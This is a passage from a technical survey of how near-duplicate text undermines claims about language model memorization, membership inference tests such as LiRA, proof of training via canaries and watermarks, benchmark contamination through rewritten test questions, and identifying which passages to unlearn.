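so a continuation can be probable after a prompt just because it is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large. That is a fair warning about boilerplate. But the 40% is a poor estimate of how much a model can recite without memorizing, since near-copies seem to account for most of it. The true share is probably much closer to 1%. It could be somewhat higher, because the 5-gram filter also deleted text from which the model could have learned the patterns.

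### Passages that only seem to come from one copy

Even when nothing has been deleted, a model can seem to recite text it saw only once. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. Of the sequences it could recite, 6% were rare in its training data, and some of those seemed to occur only once. Huang and colleagues examined the rare sequences by hand and found that 54% followed a template, with the prompt usually supplying the part that varies. Another 21% had variants with different spacing, punctuation or wording, which a search for exact strings misses. A further 17% were number sequences or repetitions, and the last 8% combined common phrases in a way the prompt made clear.

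In an example from a Stanford AI Lab blog post, Pythia is given part of a list of medical abbreviations, ending just after "SGOT:". The model writes out the enzyme's full name and continues to the next abbreviation, exactly as in the source. The passage occurs once in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, but a checkpoint saved before training reached it produced the same text. The match therefore doesn't show that the model memorized the passage from a single reading.

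Using an earlier checkpoint from the same run as a reference model takes little extra compute. The checkpoint has the same seed and has never trained on the passage, provided that no copy came earlier. If it can recite the passage, then the model could have done so without training on it. But the checkpoint has also trained on less of everything else, so it may fail to recite the passage simply because it is a weaker model.

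Huang and colleagues also tested single exposures directly. They took passages published after the Pile was compiled, put each into one training batch and continued training for 200 steps. At best, the model with 6.9 billion weights could recite about 12 tokens in a row when the batch held 128 sequences. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, and larger batches weakened the effect. When the passage's tokens were shuffled, the model could recite only about five in a row.

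An exact completion in the deletion experiment must match 25 tokens, so the model probably learned few of the 151,598 passages from a single reading. The exact filter removed about 17 million tokens, or 0.05% of the corpus, which is roughly two exact copies per passage. Near-copies probably also contributed much to the base model's ability to recite these passages, and the exact filter did not remove them.

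Part of the explanation is that a model doesn't have to store every token it recites. Huang and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at one token of a prompt with a state from unrelated text, and checked whether the next recited token changed. The first *Harry Potter* book opens by introducing Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, who are perfectly normal, "thank you very much". The model's choice of "thank" depended on the Dursleys' name, but its choice of "much" depended only on the nearby "thank" and "very", as it would in any English sentence. The model also recited the line from prompts with the name Weasley or Slytherin instead. If ordinary prediction fills in the easy tokens, a near-copy of a passage only has to supply the rest.

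### How much an altered copy counts

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured what near-copies contribute. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and made altered copies of each. They flipped a coin for each passage to decide whether it and all its altered copies went into the data. They continued training four small open models on the data and measured how well membership inference could tell the inserted passages from those left out. For comparison, they repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies.

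The result is ρ, the number of exact copies equivalent to one altered copy. If adding ten altered copies makes a passage as easy to detect as adding six exact copies would, ρ is 0.6. The first two rows below give ranges across models. The other rows are for GPT-Neo, and the range for paraphrases covers three paraphrasing models.

| Change to each copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
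| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| A random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| A random token inserted after every token | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

A copy with a random token inserted after every 20 tokens shares no run of 21 tokens with the original, so a 50-gram filter would never find it. Yet it contributes more than four fifths as much to memorization as an exact copy does.

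Paraphrases contribute little to a model's memorization of a passage's wording, and what they do contribute seems to come mostly from the words they keep. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared the most wording with the originals and also had the highest ρ. Replacing 15 tokens at random destroys a passage's meaning, but such a copy still had a ρ of 0.43, higher than any paraphrase. Models can still learn facts from paraphrases, as Wei and colleagues found with their invented biographies.

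Near-copies are also very common. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They took passages with about 1,000 exact copies and estimated that each had around 4,000 further copies within 14 edits. At that distance, ρ lies between 0.6 and 1. If the contributions add up, deleting the 1,000 exact copies leaves the equivalent of 2,400 to 4,000 exact copies, or 71% to 80% of the original total. Many of these near-copies come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details.

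In the experiments behind ρ, the training data contained every inserted passage together with its altered copies. ρ therefore measures how much the copies add when the original is present, not what a model learns without it. The deletion experiment shows that, for natural text, near-copies alone can be enough for a model to recite a passage.

### Whether any choice of n would do

Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They chose texts too recent for the models to have seen, such as a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. Depending on the method, they surrounded pieces of the text with random tokens, replaced scattered tokens, or changed the capitalization, so that no version shared an n-gram with the original for a chosen n. They then fine-tuned open models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights on these versions.

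Many of the models learned to produce the original, some word for word. Even the smallest did so when half the tokens in each version were random. Each original token still appears in about half the versions, while any particular random substitute is rare, so the original token is the best prediction at every position. Larger models generally did better. Training on isolated pieces worked poorly unless they were long.

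No one could have made these versions without having the original text. Liu and colleagues think this shows the real weakness of n-gram membership, which is that the definition considers only the stored text. It ignores other information that reaches the training algorithm, including what the people who prepared the data knew. They do not attribute the weakness to the value of n or the measure of similarity.

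The deletion experiment supports only part of this conclusion. On ordinary web text, a filter with a smaller n catches steadily more of what the model can recite. The 10-gram filter kept 98% of the corpus, and the retrained model could still complete 2.6% of the passages, apparently mostly templates and lists. That is a decent compromise for someone concerned with wording. Liu and colleagues found no remaining passage that the model had completed without near-copies or an obvious pattern to go on, and they say they couldn't force a completion with natural data. The claim that every n fails therefore rests mainly on deliberately altered texts. Those matter a great deal if a dishonest developer might be hiding test questions in the training data, but much less for an ordinary web crawl.

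Better measures of similarity, which Liu and colleagues recommend, would also help. A search that ignored capitalization would catch the versions with changed capitals, and one that counted the edits between two passages would catch the misquoted amendment. But each of these fixes handles a known kind of alteration, and someone who wants to evade the search can invent another.

Their diagnosis suggests a definition based on origin, in which a record contains X if somebody made it from X. This would cover the scrambled news article and the misquoted amendment but not the ten times table. It is close to what a copyright holder or a person with a privacy complaint means. But it is hard to apply because we rarely know what a web page's author copied, and it is even harder to apply when X is a whole book that thousands of pages quote.

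*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, which shares one author with the deletion study, Percy Liang, rejects the inference that recitation is unreliable evidence of training. It defines membership by distance. A sequence s is a member if the training data contains any sequence y of the same length with

d(y, s) ≤ ε

where the researcher chooses the distance d and the tolerance ε. With a modest tolerance, the Sixth Amendment is still a member after exact deletion, and a model that recites it is giving correct evidence. Choosing ε raises the same difficulty as choosing n, but the paper doesn't leave everything to the definition. It also requires a comparison with similar text that the model can't have seen. On Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 with 32 billion weights reproduced 7.54% of ten-token continuations from its training data, and about 1.84% of those from comparable text outside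 it. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was thus ordinary prediction.

This comparison works well for patterns. A model can continue a multiplication table it has never seen as easily as one it has, so reciting the table isn't evidence that the model saw it. The comparison is less useful for the list of presidents, because a fair test would need a similar list of facts that the model had not picked up elsewhere. For facts this widely known, there may be no such list.

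## News articles with near-copies and sentences with counted copies

The deletion experiment changed the training data and measured the effect on a model. Membership inference instead uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a record was in its training data. The simplest test checks whether the model has a low loss on the record, where loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token. But a model can also have a low loss on a routine weather report that it never trained on.

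To correct for this, a tester has to know what the loss would have been if the model had not trained on the record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method of training imitations of the target model on known data to learn how a model treats the records it trained on. One test case was a set of hospital discharge records, where merely being in the data is sensitive.

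A later version called LiRA, short for likelihood ratio attack, calibrates the test for each record separately. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) still describes it as the gold standard for high-precision verdicts. The tester trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, measures each one's loss on it, and fits a bell curve to each group. The target model's score is then

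log p(loss | record in) − log p(loss | record out)

Suppose models have a loss of about 3.0 on a news article if they trained without it and about 2.7 if they trained with it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.75, the score is 3, meaning this loss is about 20 times as probable with the article as without it. If the tester sets the threshold at a loss of 2.77, the test would wrongly flag only 1% of models trained without the article, which is its nominal false positive rate.

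Suppose the target model never trained on the article, but did train on the versions that six other newspapers printed. Its loss could easily be 2.75 as well. The test may then give the wrong answer, depending on whether the tester's reference models had those six versions in their data.

### Four worlds

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, treat the presence of the record and the presence of its near-duplicate family as separate facts. Together they give four possible worlds:

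| | No family member in the data | Family in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Record not in the data | H00 | H01 |
| Record in the data | H10 | H11 |

The usual test compares H10 with H00. Comparing H11 with H01 shows whether the record leaves a trace of its own when its near-copies are also present. Comparing H01 with H00 shows whether the near-copies alone leave a trace.

A tester who calibrates on H00 has no control over errors in H01. To prove this, let A be the set of scores that lead to the verdict "member", and let P00(A) and P01(A) be the probabilities of such a score in the two worlds where the record is absent. The tester chooses A so that P00(A) ≤ α, where α is the nominal rate. The worst false positive rate over both worlds is

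max{P00(A), P01(A)}

and the tester's choice limits only the first term. The second can be as high as 1. For example, if every model trained on the family scores in A and no model trained without it does, then P00(A) is zero and the test passes its calibration perfectly, yet it is wrong every time in H01. The proof assumes nothing about the kind of score or about which texts count as near-copies.

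If a share π of the absent records have family in the data, the overall false positive rate is the weighted average

(1 − π) · P00(A) + π · P01(A)

Liu and colleagues measured an error rate of 99.7% on news articles when the family was present. If the nominal rate is 1% and 10% of absent records have a family present, the real rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.997 = 0.1087, or about 10.9%. Among 1,000 absent records, the test would wrongly flag 9 of the 900 without families and nearly all of the 100 with them.

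Such a rate makes the test useless wherever members are rare. If only ten of 1,000 queried records were in the training data, the test would correctly flag at most ten records and falsely flag about 108. Rare members are a problem even without near-copies. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision, the share of its "member" verdicts that are right, drops well below its near-perfect published values when members are rare and the target model is well regularized. LiRA's scores still rank records usefully, so an auditor could use them to decide which records to check first.

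An earlier paper, *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022), showed that attacks often mistake records similar to a training record for members of the training set. Rezaei and Liu imagined an auditor presenting an attack's result to a judge, and a company responding by running the same attack on similar records it had never used. The four worlds also make it possible to measure how much near-copies alone change the result.

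### Two hundred syndicated news stories

Newspapers often print the same agency story with small changes, so news is a natural test. Liu and colleagues cut articles from CC-News, a public collection, into passages of 256 tokens and removed exact duplicates. They then used MinHash to find 200 passages with near-copies and chose 100 control passages without any. The closest near-copy typically had a Jaccard similarity of 0.89 to its passage.

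They fine-tuned the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights 128 times. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small new dataset. Half of the runs included the near-copies, and each run included a random selection of the passages themselves. Some of the stories might have been in Pythia's original training data, but that would affect the runs with and without a passage equally.

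Without the near-copies, the test separated members from non-members almost perfectly. With them, LiRA at a nominal 1% false positive rate classified 99.70% of the absent passages as members. The ratio of true to false positive rates fell from about 62 without near-copies to 1 with them. This ratio measures how strongly a "member" verdict supports membership, so at 1 the verdict is no evidence about whether the exact passage was in the training data.

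The 99.70% depends on setting a separate threshold for each passage. With one threshold for all passages, the false positive rate was 61% at a nominal 1% and 88% at a nominal 5%, compared with 1.2% for the controls at a nominal 5%. Separate thresholds probably produce more false positives because one passage's loss varies little from run to run, so a small shift is enough to cross the threshold. At a nominal 5%, the score proposed in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* also wrongly flagged 63% of the absent passages, and three other scores flagged between 58% and 97%.

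Liu and colleagues got a similar result with 96 fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 and passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For 56 passages with natural near-copies, the false positive rate rose from 1.4% to 81% when the near-copies were present. The rate for 32 controls was 1.9%. These near-copies were less alike than the news stories, with a median similarity of 0.60.

Deduplication didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues removed every near-copy whose similarity to a news passage was 0.8 or more, a common threshold, and fine-tuned the models again. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the test still wrongly flagged 92% of the absent passages whose closest near-copy had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% of those between 0.7 and 0.8. Even passages whose closest near-copies had been removed were wrongly flagged about two thirds of the time, because less similar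 near-copies remained.

Paraphrases caused far fewer false positives. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each passage while keeping the facts, then used the eight versions that shared the fewest word sequences with the original. When the data contained only these versions, the false positive rate was 10%, twice the nominal 5%. The false positives on news therefore come mostly from shared wording, which agrees with the low weight that Shilov and colleagues measured for paraphrases. But after heavier fine-tuning on another news dataset, paraphrases alone became easy to detect, so their effect depends on how the model was trained.

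A tester can correct for near-copies by including them in the reference models' training data, provided the tester finds enough of them. For passages with eight near-copies, including only one gave a false positive rate of 70%, against a nominal 5%. Including two lowered the rate to 19%, and including four lowered it to 6%. But someone auditing a commercial model can't search its training data, and MinHash misses some near-copies even when the data is available. A tester could instead set the threshold strictly enough for the worst case. That lowered the false positive rate to 5%, but the test then detected none of the members without near-copies and only 17% of those with them.

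Liu and colleagues recommend that an auditor who can't rule out near-copies give no verdict on the exact record and report only that the model trained on the family of near-copies. That may be enough for a journalist whose story appeared in 30 newspapers, but not if the developer bought a licence from one of them, because the dispute is then about which copy the developer used.

### Photographs and their labels

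Image classifiers behave differently. Liu and colleagues took 48 photographs from CIFAR-10 and added eight slightly shifted or distorted versions of each, with the same label. They also compared two versions of GPT-2 on AG News, a collection of short news items. One version learned to sort the items by topic, and the other learned to predict their text. The table gives the AUC for each comparison, the same measure used earlier for the inserted book passages, on which 0.5 is random guessing.

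| Task | Record, family absent | Family, record absent | Record, family present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Predicting CC-News text | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Labelling AG News items | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Predicting AG News text | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In the classifiers, the near-copies replace the record. Once they are in the data, adding the record itself makes almost no detectable difference (0.52 and 0.53). A classifier only has to get the label right, and training changes it less and less as it becomes surer of the answer. Liu and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which n copies move the score a fraction n/(n + λ) of the way to its maximum. Adding the record to k near-copies then moves it by a further

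(k + 1)/(k + 1 + λ) − k/(k + λ) = λ / ((k + λ)(k + 1 + λ))

With λ = 3.5, which fitted the photographs best, the record moves the score by 0.22 when it is alone and by 0.024, about a ninth as much, when it has eight near-copies. The model treats near-copies as exact copies and fits the measurements only roughly.

A language model has to predict every token, and each additional time it trains on a text can still lower its loss on that text. Even when the training data already contained eight exact copies of a WikiText passage, tests could usually detect whether it also contained a ninth. So a tester who knew the whole family could still detect the exact record in a language model, but not in a classifier.

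The AG News comparison is the best evidence that the task causes the difference, because both versions used the same network, records and families. However, the classifier had a weaker signal to begin with, with an AUC of only 0.61 when the record was alone. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues measured how much of the record's effect, relative to the random variation between runs, remained when the family was present. The share was 27% for the classifier and 86% for the text predictor.

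### Counting copies in open corpora

All the language-model results above come from fine-tuning. Single records are much harder to detect after pretraining, the first stage of training on a huge corpus. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that three membership tests did little better than chance on sequences that occurred once in the training data, while the AUC reached 0.90 for sequences with many copies. The models also generated a sequence with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy, so the rate grew roughly as the cube of the number of copies.

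Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran a larger evaluation in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They tried five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, using texts from the Pile's training set as members and texts from its held-out test set as non-members. No test reached an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code.

Part of the explanation is that the non-members weren't very new to the models. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in each held-out text also occurred in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for medical papers and 76.9% for code. When they kept only held-out texts with at most 20% overlap, the AUC of the loss test on the largest model rose from 0.516 to 0.666 for Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 for medical papers. These texts approximate H00 better, but they are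 also unusual, and a model may predict them badly for that reason alone. Choosing non-members by date has a similar effect. Recent Wikipedia articles had only 13.9% overlap, and using them as non-members raised one test's score from 0.579 to 0.796.

Duan and colleagues also found that after they replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the loss test no longer classified the text as a member. Here the alteration was in the text under test, while in the news experiment the alterations were in the training data, which explains the apparent contradiction between the results. A random token in the middle of a sentence is very improbable, so it raises the loss of the text under test, which in the news experiment was ordinary prose.

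All these studies except Kandpal's sort texts into members and non-members. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted copies instead. The developers of OLMo-2 and Pythia have published their training data, and the public index infini-gram counts the exact occurrences of any sentence in either corpus within about 30 milliseconds. Nik Khah took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels, such as *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. Most of the non-members were similar sentences with one word changed, for example "house" to "cottage", and were used only if the index found no copy of the altered sentence. The table shows how well the loss test worked on the OLMo-2 model with one billion weights.

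| Copies of the sentence in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines (median 1,192) | 0.83 |

More copies didn't help until the count passed about 1,000. The last row is based on only twelve famous lines, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.98.

These comparisons are between different sentences, and some sentences are easier to predict than others. Nik Khah therefore also compared two models on the same sentence. For each of 747 sentences he calculated

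loss in OLMo-2 − loss in Pythia

and

log(1 + copies in OLMo-2's data) − log(1 + copies in Pythia's data)

If copies matter, the first number should fall as the second rises. The two corpora differ enough to test this. One sentence from *Moby Dick* occurred about 100 times in OLMo-2's data and about ten times in Pythia's. Nik Khah compared sentences only with others from the same novel, since one model might be better at predicting Melville's prose in general. The rank correlation was −0.084 for models with about 7 billion weights and −0.065 for models with about 13 billion, where −1 would be a perfect relation. Differences in copy count explained less than 1% of the variation, and the larger models' result could be due to chance.

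The choice of non-members strongly affected the scores. The original sentence had a lower loss than its edited version in over 90% of pairs, and the gap was about the same whether the training data held one copy of the original or several hundred. A test that compared each sentence with its edit would therefore look like an excellent membership detector, even though it only detected that Jane Austen's word was better than its replacement. For the twelve famous lines, replacing the edits with ordinary sentences written for the study raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.94, although with so few lines that difference is also uncertain. Some of the increase may be the effect of the family, because an edited line belongs to H01 of the four worlds, since its original is in the data, while a newly written sentence belongs to H00.

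Nik Khah concludes that strong evidence of membership appears only in cases where it can't be interpreted. Sentences with over 1,000 copies are famous, and famous lines are common in both corpora, so comparing the corpora can't separate the effect of the copies from whatever else makes a line easy to predict. But he also reports that, for the same twelve lines, the gap between original and edit grew from 0.55 in the smallest model to 0.93 in the largest. The lines were equally famous for every model, so better memorization by the larger models is a likely explanation.

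Models may start to remember a text at fewer than 1,000 copies. In Wei and colleagues' larger model, 64 inserted copies were enough for almost perfect detection. Those passages were longer, which gives a test more tokens to average over, and the non-members were randomly excluded passages rather than close edits of the members. Exact counts also miss every reprint with different punctuation. Shilov and colleagues' estimate of four near-copies for each exact copy suggests that many of Nik Khah's low counts are far too low, and such errors weaken a correlation.

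### Why fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace

The CC-News experiment fine-tuned Pythia on roughly 6,000 passages, about 1.5 million tokens in total, while Pythia's original training used about 300 billion tokens. Each passage therefore made up a far larger share of the fine-tuning data than it would have of the pretraining data, and little other training followed it. In pretraining, billions of tokens may follow a record and overwrite its effect. Wei and colleagues' experiments showed both influences, the first with a larger corpus and the second with early insertion.

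Weak tests could also have explained the poor results on pretrained models, since few researchers have the compute to train LiRA's reference models at that scale. To check this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues pretrained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to one billion weights, on web text from C4 (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). Their attacks, each using 128 reference models, reached an AUC of at most 0.699 on models trained for one pass over the amount of data usually recommended for their size, and 0.553 on the largest model.

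Repetition made records clearly easier to detect. The AUC was 0.620 for a model with 44 million weights that read its whole dataset once, and 0.744 for the same kind of model that read half of the data twice, which takes the same amount of training. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Records from late in training were also easier to detect. The limits found by Duan and colleagues thus seem to come mainly from pretraining, although better tests do detect somewhat more.

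Hayes and colleagues trained each reference model on a random half of the data, so "without the record" is an average over H00 and H01, as in the earlier experiment with 400 models and counterfactual memorization.

### Whether "seen" is a matter of degree

This suggests treating "seen" as a quantity, at least for questions about a model's behaviour. If one copy of a record has almost no effect on a model and a thousand copies have a strong effect, we can't infer much about what the model learned from the record just by knowing it was in the training data.

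Shilov and colleagues counted each altered copy as a fraction of an exact one, which gives one possible unit for measuring exposure. Suppose the training data contains a record once, along with 20 paraphrases that each count as 0.2 of an exact copy. The total exposure is equivalent to five exact copies, and deleting the record reduces it to four. "The model that never saw the record" would still have 80% of the original exposure. This calculation assumes that the contributions can be added together, which is roughly true for some language models but false for the photograph classifiers.

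No single number would be enough, though, because a record's effects on a model don't all increase together. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data of one of Hayes and colleagues' models, 713 were. Yet extracting even the easiest of these with 90% confidence would have taken more than 230,000 attempts. Wei and colleagues found that a model can memorize one fact from a biography and not another. A useful measure of exposure would have to be defined for the specific behaviour it is meant to predict.

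Other questions do have a yes-or-no answer. Whether a company downloaded a particular file depends on what the company did, not on how much the model learned, so it's a mistake to expect to find the answer in the model's loss.

### Can anyone prove membership from outside?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that it can't be done for commercial models with the usual tests. Someone who accuses a developer has to show that the test would rarely accuse an innocent one. If T is the test's score for a model f and a record x, and S is the range of scores that counts as proof, the false positive rate is

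P(T(f, x) is in S), where f is a model trained on D ∖ {x}

To estimate this, the accuser would have to train many models on the developer's data without x. But the accuser doesn't have the data, doesn't know the exact training procedure and couldn't afford to repeat it.

Testers use various substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues criticize each. News articles that appeared after the model's training mention new events, so the model may predict them worse for that reason. Articles published just before and just after data collection ended are more alike, but they help only authors who published in that window, and the developer may have visited their site long before.

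An author's unpublished drafts are a more promising substitute. If a model predicts the published version much better than equally good drafts, it may have been trained on that version, but it may instead have learned from other pages written about it. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained only on Wikipedia, with no text from the novels, would still find the version with Harry Potter more probable, because Wikipedia has many articles about him. For a fair comparison, someone would have to rewrite the whole web as if the books had been about Leo Osborne, and then train a model on it.

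Outsiders can't make this comparison, but the developer has the data and the training code, and a court could order it to train reference models. Hayes and colleagues have shown that thousands of runs are feasible for small models, but the cost rules this out for the largest ones. Their results also suggest that the verdict on a single record would often be close to a coin toss and could change with the random seed.

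Zhang and colleagues also ask whether the comparison should include training sets that contain something very similar to x. Under their definition it should, because their innocent developer removes x and keeps everything else. If x is an article and the data also held 20 reprints of it, the reprints stay, and the test has to detect the difference between 21 versions and 20. Calibrating the test this way would avoid the false accusations that Liu and colleagues found. But it would leave very little to detect, and the test would probably reach no verdict for an author whose words the model had been trained on 20 times.

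Liu and colleagues suggest claiming only that the model trained on the family, which makes the trace easier to detect. This doesn't answer Zhang and colleagues' main objection, because the accuser would still need models trained on the developer's data without the family to know how often the test is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. In the first, the accuser gets the model to produce a long passage word for word. If a prompt has very many plausible continuations, all about equally likely for a model that never trained on the passage, such a model is very unlikely to produce the right one by chance. Near-copies in the training data undermine the assumption of equal likelihood because they can make the right continuation more likely. Near-copies alone can be enough for recitation, as in the deletion experiment, so a recited passage is good evidence that its wording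 was in the data in some form, but not that a particular record was.

The second kind is a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice. The author's software adds it before publication, and a model picks it up in training. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which detection succeeded when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark, but any one author could supply far less than 5% of a web corpus.

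The third is a canary, a random string that the author hides in a web page. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article. There are N = 1 billion possible numbers, and the accuser ranks them all by the model's loss. The rule is to accuse the developer only if the true number is among the k with the lowest loss. If the model had no contact with the number, the true one is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of a false accusation is at most

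k/N

With k = 10 million, that is 1%. The numbers that the newspaper didn't choose serve as the comparison, so nobody has to train a second model.

This only works for text published with a canary already in it. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a single copy would usually go undetected, so the newspaper should repeat the number on many pages. If another site mirrors the article along with its hidden number, a developer who trained on the mirror and never visited the newspaper would fail the test. The canary can prove that text from the newspaper's page reached the model, but only the developer's records can show which site the developer got it from.

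## Deleting content that is spread over many documents

A random number hidden in a web page turns up elsewhere only if somebody copies it. Most of what people want a model not to have seen is harder to trace. A teacher can reword a test problem, a journalist can quote a song's chorus in an article, and a reader can infer a fact from several pages when none of them states it. Searches for near-copies miss much of this material, so somebody has to decide what counts as part of the data before anyone can delete it and retrain the model.

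### Test questions in other words

Developers usually remove test questions from their training data by searching for shared strings. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, pieces of solutions and discussions survive this and can still lead a model to the right answer. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues reworded the questions of several well-known tests so that n-gram checks no longer matched them, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the reworded versions. It scored about as well as GPT-4, a far larger model and the strongest available at the time.

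Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates of test questions in the training data of Olmo 3. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, even if the wording is completely different or the item is a more general problem. They searched all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. To find candidates, they turned every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. A language model then judged the closest matches.

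Every problem in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. The usual filters caught very few of these duplicates. GPT-4's check for 50 shared characters removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones, and all the tested methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that tolerates differences in wording, and lists 36 test items that only this kind of search flagged as contaminated.

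The 76% may be too high. When the researchers checked the judge against pairs they had labelled by hand, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, with 100 candidates for each problem, more than 99% of problems would have at least one false duplicate. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs and must have removed many of the errors, but if both judges wrongly accepted only 1.4% of non-duplicates, errors could account for the whole 76%. A safer figure is 28%, the share of CodeForces problems whose closest match is a duplicate. The MBPP result is reliable because about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, far more than errors could explain.

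Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test and measured its accuracy on both halves. One test was MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories. Without fine-tuning, the model got 66.0% right on MuSR and 46.4% on MBPP.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, duplicated half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, duplicated half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
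| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6% | – | 48.8% |

On MuSR, training on a rewritten question helped as much as training on the original, and it helped just as much with the questions in the other half. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied exercises, while rewritten ones helped with both halves. On a set of logic puzzles, however, rewritten versions barely helped, and the most heavily rewritten ones lowered accuracy by almost nine points. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the worked solutions for the duplicates, so part of the gain may come from imitating its reasoning.

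A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise, so they put four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR questions into a set of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and trained three models on it. After ten passes through the data, these models beat the same models trained on clean data by 13 to 17 points on those 125 questions and by 10 to 11 points on the other 125. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data had got worse. Four versions of each question is realistic, but together the rewritten questions made up 5% of the data, and the gain on the other 125 presumably depends on that total.

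This gain makes the reference model hard to specify. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model would have scored on one MuSR question if it had never seen that question. Deleting paraphrases of the question isn't enough, because paraphrases of neighbouring questions help about as much. Deleting everything that helps would eventually remove all practice at the skill the test is meant to measure. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the duplicate that Spiesberger and colleagues print is a documented function that does exactly this. Its author probably never saw MBPP. A model that had read no code for flattening lists would be a poor stand-in for the same model without contamination.

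Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report a second test of the same skill next to each score. If a model improves on only one of the tests, it has probably learned that test rather than the skill. This method doesn't require retraining a model, but the second test must be good. Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing throughout on the test they paired with MuSR, so its lack of improvement there means little. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so these duplicates taught the model something more general.

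### A song in 147 documents

Someone who wants a song or a book removed normally names the work, but an unlearning algorithm needs passages. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied how to get from the name to the passages, and built a benchmark called CleanSlate from 4,616 hit songs and 50 books.

In one of Olmo 3's training sets, exact matches of 25 words or more cover 56% of the lyrics of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", and text from the song occurs in at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics pages, the words appear online in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob, a food review and a programming answer on Stack Overflow that uses them as filler text. Lyrics can spread quickly. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on the last day of 2024, and exact matches of at least 50 words covered the whole song in the January 2025 snapshot of Common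 Crawl, a public archive of the web. Some lines had more than 10,000 matches.

New works also reuse words from older texts. "Red Terror", a song by The Weeknd, quotes a poem from 1910, so about a fifth of the song's text matches training data collected before the song's release. Models can also predict lyrics they have never seen when those lyrics are repetitive. The Weeknd's "Drive" is newer than Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, but two models from these families still assign high probability to parts of its repetitive chorus.

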